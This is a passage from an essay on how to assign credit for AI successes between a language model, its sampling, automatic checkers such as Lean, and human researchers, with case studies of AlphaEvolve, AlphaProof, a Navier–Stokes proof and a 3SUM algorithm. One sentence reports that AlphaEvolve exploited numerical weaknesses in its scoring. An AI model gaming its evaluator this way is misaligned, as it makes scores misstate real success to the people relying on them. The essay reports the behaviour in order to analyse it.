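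Differences in what the base models had already learned probably explain much of the disagreement. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL* (2025) found gains at 128 tries only when the base model had seen little of the task before and the training problems were neither too easy nor too hard for it. Yue and colleagues relied heavily on school and competition mathematics, which is among the subjects base models have seen most. In *AuXSpec* (2026), the task was to write formal descriptions of what a program should do. Given 256 tries at each problem, the model solved 33 problems only after reinforcement learning and one only before it.

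Training does not always extend to combinations of skills, either. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that had mastered two mathematical skills separately usually failed on problems that needed both. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, had more success with a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Their models learned to handle more numbers than they had been trained on, as well as forms of expression that were not in the training problems.

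### Creating ability and concentrating it

If Yue and colleagues are right, the base model could already produce the good solutions because of what it learned by predicting human text, and training on the checker's verdicts only made them more frequent. If the opposing results are typical, the model can produce some solutions only because it learned from those verdicts, and its own attempts during training help explain how it gained the ability.

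However, concentrating ability can also be a way of gaining it. Yue and colleagues note that even random typing would eventually produce a correct solution, given an astronomical number of tries. In that sense the typist "already has" the answer to every three-letter puzzle, but if she learned to give the right one first, nobody would say she had merely become more efficient. On the success-rate theories of ability, a model whose single-try success rate rises from 10% to 28% has gained ability, even if its coverage did not grow.

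The comparison at 256 tries also still relies on a checker. If a model solves a problem once in 256 tries, picking out the correct attempt takes about 8 bits of information. If training raises its success rate on that problem to one in two, it takes only 1 bit. The trained model now does most of the selecting that the checker used to do, and continues to do it without the checker.

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, observed this in a small model. They taught it to solve puzzles in an unfamiliar arithmetic by working either forwards from the start or backwards from the result. Each method suited one of two types of puzzle, but the model at first chose between them at random and was right about 80% of the time. After reinforcement learning on harder puzzles, it matched the method to the puzzle and was right at least 95% of the time. Models that knew only one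 method levelled off at 50% to 60% on the same puzzles. The training added no new method, and the researchers describe its main effect as selection. After training, the model made that selection itself before it wrote an answer, and it needed no checker to tell it which method to use.

The better choice of model can therefore depend on whether a checker is available. For someone who needs a single answer to an Omni-MATH problem and can't test it, the trained version of Qwen2.5-7B is the better choice. The base model would do slightly better if there were a reliable checker and time for 256 attempts, because it is more likely to produce at least one correct answer for the checker to find.

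## A language model that writes proofs and a program that checks them

Mathematicians already have a checker reliable enough for 256 attempts or many more. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs in enough detail that a program can check every step. The program almost never accepts a wrong proof and, like the padlock in the typist's puzzle, it works even if nobody knows a right answer beforehand. Language models can now write proofs in Lean. When one succeeds, who gets the credit depends partly on what we count as the model and what we count as its surroundings.

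### When a model "tries"

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, apply the conditional analysis of ability to language models. That analysis depends on what someone would do if she tried, and it isn't obvious that a language model ever tries to do anything, so Harding and Sharadin replace trying with something they can test. On their account, a model can do a task if and only if, under some background conditions, its output reliably succeeds when the best explanation of that output is that it was aimed at the task.

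Changing the question can show whether an output was aimed at a task. Suppose a model answers "57" when someone asks for 23 + 34. If the output was aimed at addition, the answer should change when 23 becomes 24, but not when the question becomes "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" A model instructed to output 57 whatever the question fails the first part of this test. A model instructed to pick a random number between 50 and 60 fails the second, since its answer will probably change even though the sum hasn't.

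An attempt doesn't have to succeed. For example, a model that responds to the numbers but makes carrying mistakes is still attempting to add, and those mistakes count against its ability. The evaluator discards any output that wasn't an attempt, even if it happened to be right.

The test also detects some successes that come from memory or a lucky shortcut. Harding and Sharadin give the example of Kevin, who sorts Ming vases from forgeries. He may always be right because he has seen these vases before, with labels, or because the forgeries happen to be in the worst condition. Testing him on new vases would show whether he can recognize forgeries without such help. Disguising the names in Blocks World tested GPT-4 in a similar way.

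Harding and Sharadin don't think the test settles every case. Two processes that always give the same outputs will both pass or both fail, so researchers may have to look inside the model to tell them apart. The test is easier to apply to proofs than to tasks such as translation, where almost any change to the input also changes the right answer. Renaming the variables in a theorem shouldn't matter, but replacing "less than" with "greater than" should.

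### The model boundary

A language model is, at its core, a mathematical function that takes a list of tokens and scores every token in the vocabulary as a possible next one. A separate sampling procedure turns the scores into probabilities and picks a token. Other software, which engineers call scaffolding, may add hidden instructions, filter the outputs or run code that the model has written.

Harding and Sharadin identify the model with the core function alone and treat sampling and scaffolding as background conditions. They think this fits research practice, since researchers often vary both while testing what they regard as a single model. But they call the choice "largely conventional".

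A narrow boundary can credit the model with the checker's contribution, even though it leaves the checker outside the model. On this account, the model only has to succeed reliably in some background conditions. If those can include 300 samples and a perfect checker, a model that is right once in a hundred tries will succeed about 95% of the time, and so it has the ability. If we instead treat the model and the checker as one larger system, the 95% success rate belongs to the system, and the model's own rate is still 1%.

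The requirement that the model try rules out the worst results, such as crediting a model that guesses at random. Harding and Sharadin imagine such a model, UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks every token at random. If the right answer is a single token from a vocabulary of 100,000, UNIFORM with 300,000 samples and a perfect checker would also find it about 95% of the time. But UNIFORM isn't trying to answer the question, because its scores never depend on it.

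The test works only if we apply it before the checker filters the answers. The answers that get past the checker change when 23 becomes 24 and stay the same when only the wording changes, because the checker rejects all the others. If we tested those answers, UNIFORM would seem to be trying. The typist's strings fail the test for the same reason UNIFORM's scores do, although the strings her friend hands in would pass.

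The model that is right once in a hundred tries is harder to classify, because each sample may be a real attempt. If so, whether the model can do the task depends on whether the background conditions are allowed to include a checker, which the definition doesn't specify.

Harding and Sharadin's discussion of content filters suggests an answer. Suppose a filter catches every harmful output before a user sees it. They say that the model and filter together can't produce harmful text, but that the model alone still can, much as a person can still break vases even if one particular vase is in bubble wrap. If the filter takes no ability away from the model, it would be consistent to say that a checker that removes wrong outputs adds none. A majority vote over the model's own answers could still count as a background condition, since it needs no checker.

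Someone might reply that only the whole system has the ability, because users never deal with the core function by itself and a function that only scores tokens can't output a proof. By the same reasoning, Peacocke's patient and her neurophysiologist counted as one larger agent. Harding and Sharadin partly agree. They say it makes sense to treat scaffolding as part of the model if it stays the same in every evaluation, and that complex scaffolding around many calls to a model can amount to a new model.

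That is sensible for someone deciding whether to use a product, who only needs to know how often it works. It is less helpful for assigning credit, because a system's success rate doesn't show which part is responsible for its successes. A company could also make the checker's contribution part of "the model" just by never testing the two separately.

### Sampling and authorship

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models don't author their outputs, and the argument applies wherever we draw the boundary. Keshet says the randomness of sampling introduces "indeterminacy, not authorship", though getting different replies to the same prompt may look like choice. Authors can regard an action as their own, and can stand by it or disown it. Keshet thinks this requires states that mean something to whoever has them, and that language models are like thermometers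 in this respect. A thermometer's reading of 22°C means something only to the people who look at it, and if the reading is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned but hasn't made a mistake.

Some systems generate several solutions and keep the likeliest, the most common, or the one that an outside procedure scores highest. Keshet says that these systems still don't weigh reasons as reasons. On this view, a model with the proof checker Lean attached is no more an author than the model alone.

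Randomness matters less to the argument than the title suggests. Keshet would also deny that a model was an author if it always took the token with the highest score, which involves no randomness. Keshet describes training as learning to predict human text, with sampling only once the model is in use. This leaves out models trained on a checker's verdicts about their own samples. Keshet could reply that such training still doesn't commit a model to anything it writes.

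Keshet's conclusion is about moral responsibility, which stays with the people who design and use these systems. That doesn't rule out a model's ability as an explanation for its success. For example, a good thermometer's accuracy explains why its reading is right, even though the thermometer isn't morally responsible for the reading.

### What happens when researchers remove a part

FunSearch, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, was an early system that paired a language model with an automatic evaluator. One of its tasks was to find large cap sets, which are sets of points in a certain kind of grid with no three on a line. People wrote a program that builds such a set one point at a time, but left out the function that decides which points to try first. The language model wrote many versions of this function. The evaluator ran each one, discarded those that failed and scored the rest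 by the size of the set. High-scoring versions went into the model's later prompts. After roughly a million samples, FunSearch found a set of 512 points in eight dimensions, where the previous record was 496.

AlphaEvolve, its 2025 successor, can rewrite whole programs. It found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method. Alexander Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested versions of the system with parts missing on two problems, matrix multiplication and fitting as many equal spheres as possible around a central one. In one version, the model got the same starting program every time, so the evaluator could pick out the best attempts but couldn't influence later ones. Another version kept the evaluator but used only a small language model. Both did worse than the full system.

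The first comparison shows that AlphaEvolve depended on feedback as well as filtering. The second shows that the same evaluator achieves less with a weaker generator, so the evaluator can't deserve all the credit. Replacing the language model with random edits would be closer to the typist's case, and would show how much the evaluator could achieve without a skilled generator.

But evaluators can have gaps. When Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems in 2025, they found it good at exploiting weaknesses in the scoring, such as numerical errors. The system deserves credit for a high score obtained this way only if its task was to find such weaknesses.

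Lean leaves much less room for this, and proof systems use it in different ways. AlphaProof, another Google DeepMind system, solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Its model suggests one step at a time, and Lean either rejects the step or applies it and returns what is left to prove. Lean's responses guide the search, much as the friend's marks for correct letters guided the typist. Before solving the hardest problems, AlphaProof also trained on Lean's verdicts on variants of them. Harding and Sharadin count a retrained model as a new one, so on their view AlphaProof started and finished each of these problems with different models.

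Other systems write a whole proof before Lean checks any of it. Yong Lin, Shange Tang and colleagues (2025) tested one of these, Goedel-Prover-V2, on 244 problems. It proved 88.1% of them with 32 tries at each problem and no feedback. When it could use Lean's error messages to revise its proofs, it proved 90.4%, or five or six more problems. Some of that gain may have come from having more attempts. Lean therefore served mainly as a filter, although its verdicts had also helped to train the model.

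Researchers have also left out the proof checker. In 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad with proofs in ordinary language, which human graders marked afterwards. Lean was not used to reject bad steps, so it can't be the reason these proofs were right.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. This settled a question for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million in 2000. In the proof, a smooth force acts on a fluid that starts at rest, and the fluid's speed grows without limit in a finite time, although its energy stays finite. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a group of about 10,000 agents running on an unreleased model found the proof about 88 hours after the first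 ones started.

Lean certified this proof, but nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that Lean steered the search for it. After the agents found the proof, another model, GPT-6 Astra, spent 17 hours translating it into Lean. Lean presumably rejected some of Astra's drafts, so the two worked as a generator and a checker, but only on the translation. OpenAI doesn't say whether the agents also used Lean earlier, though they may have, because they could run code. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) describes the Lean check as giving mathematicians confidence in the result, which is consistent with Lean checking finished work.

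Even if Lean had selected the proof from all 2.7 million messages the agents sent while working on the problem, the selection would have supplied only about 21 bits of information. A proof of 10,000 characters contains about 10,000 bits, by Shannon's estimate of one bit per character.

OpenAI's staff steered the search. They asked some groups of agents to work on versions of the problem in which the fluid always stays smooth and others on versions in which it breaks down, so the agents couldn't tell from their assignments which was true. Nearly 100 agents then solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours. The staff took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the most promising of the prize problems, so they moved agents to it from the other problems and gave them the new solution. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect each group's most useful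 ideas and pass them to other groups. The group that found the proof had received this kind of guidance.

Most of the mathematics in these prompts seems to have come from the agents. The staff contributed mainly by deciding what to work on and which results to share, as the head of a large laboratory might. They deserve some credit for this, because a group might have missed the proof without a useful idea from elsewhere. OpenAI reports no comparison with groups that worked in isolation, so it is hard to say how much credit they deserve.

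It is also hard to say which model deserves the rest of the credit. During the search, OpenAI moved its agents to a further trained version of the model, so by Harding and Sharadin's standard at least two models took part, besides whatever model ran Codex. The scaffolding that connected the agents was probably complex enough to count as part of a new model. If all 10,000 agents worked for the full 88 hours, they did 880,000 hours of work, which would take one agent about 100 years. So even if a single agent could eventually have found the proof, only the larger system could have found it in a week. OpenAI credits the proof to "an internal OpenAI system".

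Priority is also disputed, as Willison (2026) summarises in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI started its search after hearing about unpublished work by him and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw that work, but that it can't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

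### The 3SUM proof

In October 2026 an algorithm discovered by Anthropic's model Claude refuted two well-known conjectures in computer science. One concerned 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps. Decades of work had made it only slightly faster, and the conjecture was that no method could lower the exponent. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowers it to 1.9992, and also lowers the exponent for finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network from 3 to 2.9995.

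The improvement is tiny in practice. For a million numbers, n²/n^1.9992 is about 1.01, without counting any extra work the new algorithm does at each step. But many other conjectures depended on these two, so the result matters a great deal in theory.

Researchers already knew how to turn both problems into a question about multiplying a tall, narrow matrix by a short, wide one, where only some entries of the product matter. Computing those entries one at a time is slow, and so is computing the whole product. Claude's algorithm adapts Don Coppersmith's 1982 method to perform only the operations needed to compute those entries. It starts from one of Arnold Schönhage's algebraic identities from 1981. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other identities, without success. After Claude found the algorithm, they simplified, strengthened and extended it.

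We can apply the removal test roughly here. Two experts who had tried much the same approach did not find the algorithm without Claude. If the experts had not been involved, there would still have been an algorithm that refuted the conjectures, though probably one that was harder to understand. Claude also verified the paper's main results in Lean, and at least some of this checking came after the discovery, since those results include the authors' improvements. The test is rough because the experts might have found the right identity eventually, and because Claude's share of the credit also depends on how much direction it had before it found the algorithm.

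In the Navier–Stokes case, people contributed during the search by moving agents and passing on ideas. Alman and Vassilevska Williams say they contributed after the discovery. They did more than an editor who accepts or rejects a manuscript, and they deserve credit for their improvements, but those improvements don't explain how Claude found the original algorithm.

Later that month, *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (Karingula and Lovett, 2026) gave a simpler proof with weaker exponents. The proof computes each wanted entry by adding six products that the entry shares with others and subtracting one product of its own, and the sharing produces the savings. A large group of AI agents explored possible simplifications. Karingula and Lovett were partly selectors, since they judged the agents' arguments, but they also directed the work and refined the proof with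 further help from AI.

They credit the central idea to Alman and Vassilevska Williams, who had credited the algorithm to Claude. There is good reason to cite people this way, because they take responsibility for their papers and Claude can't. But someone who read the citation as a record of whose ability produced the idea would credit the wrong party.

### Earned and supplied success

A success can also come from information the generator obtained while working. In *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory*, Luo and Peng (2026) call the question of where a success came from "success provenance". They study agents that can look things up during a test, and ask whether a right answer depended on information that the test wasn't supposed to provide.

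The researchers gave three language models the same questions under three conditions. In the first, the models had only the information the test allowed. In the second, the researchers added a sentence containing the right answer to one of the documents the models could find. In the third, they added the same sentence with a wrong answer of the same type and similar length. The third condition matters because an extra sentence might change a model's behaviour regardless of its content. The table shows the percentage of right answers in 540 trials per condition (135 questions asked through four kinds of tool).

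| Model | Nothing added | Right answer added | Wrong answer added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.0% | 70.9% | 45.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 67.0% | 83.9% | 60.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.0% | 83.3% | 64.3% |

The models did 19 to 26 percentage points better with the right answer than with the wrong one, so their success depended on the sentence's content. Part of that gap came from the wrong answer, which lowered scores by 7 or 8 points compared with adding nothing. The right answer raised them by 11 to 18 points.

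Adding the right answer also made the models harder to compare. The larger Qwen model scored 5 points above the smaller one when both had to produce the right answer themselves, but 0.6 points below it when the right answer was added. The margin of error is too wide to show that the order reversed.

Looking for a suspicious document in the record of a trial doesn't always reveal where an answer came from. Luo and Peng tested a detector that looks for a single document containing the words of both the question and the model's answer. In the first experiment, the detector scored a randomly chosen supplied success higher than a randomly chosen earned one at least 92% of the time. They then split the answer between two documents. For example, one said that a film was dedicated to someone identified only by a code, and the other said that the code stood for Sam Phillips. On 36 such questions,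 the two models still did 12 and 15 points better with the right answer than with the wrong one. But the detector now scored the supplied success higher only 38% of the time for one model and 14% for the other, which is worse than chance.

These were small, older models, and the researchers planted the answers themselves, so the figures don't show how often agents pick up answers in ordinary tests. The study also had no checker selecting the outputs, but researchers could use a similar design to measure what a checker contributes. They could compare a real checker with a sham one that accepts the same number of answers at random. If the checker only filters, the answers the sham checker accepts will be right about as often as the generator's first answers, and any improvement over that rate must come from the real checker's ability to tell right from wrong. If the checker also sends back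 criticism, a comparison with sham criticism would show whether the generator uses the content of the criticism or just benefits from another try.

This requires many trials, which are expensive for the largest results. Willison estimates that the output from all of OpenAI's attempts on the prize problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. Few people will pay that much to repeat the search with uninformative prompts, so the original prompts and messages may be the best evidence we get about who deserves credit for the Navier–Stokes proof.
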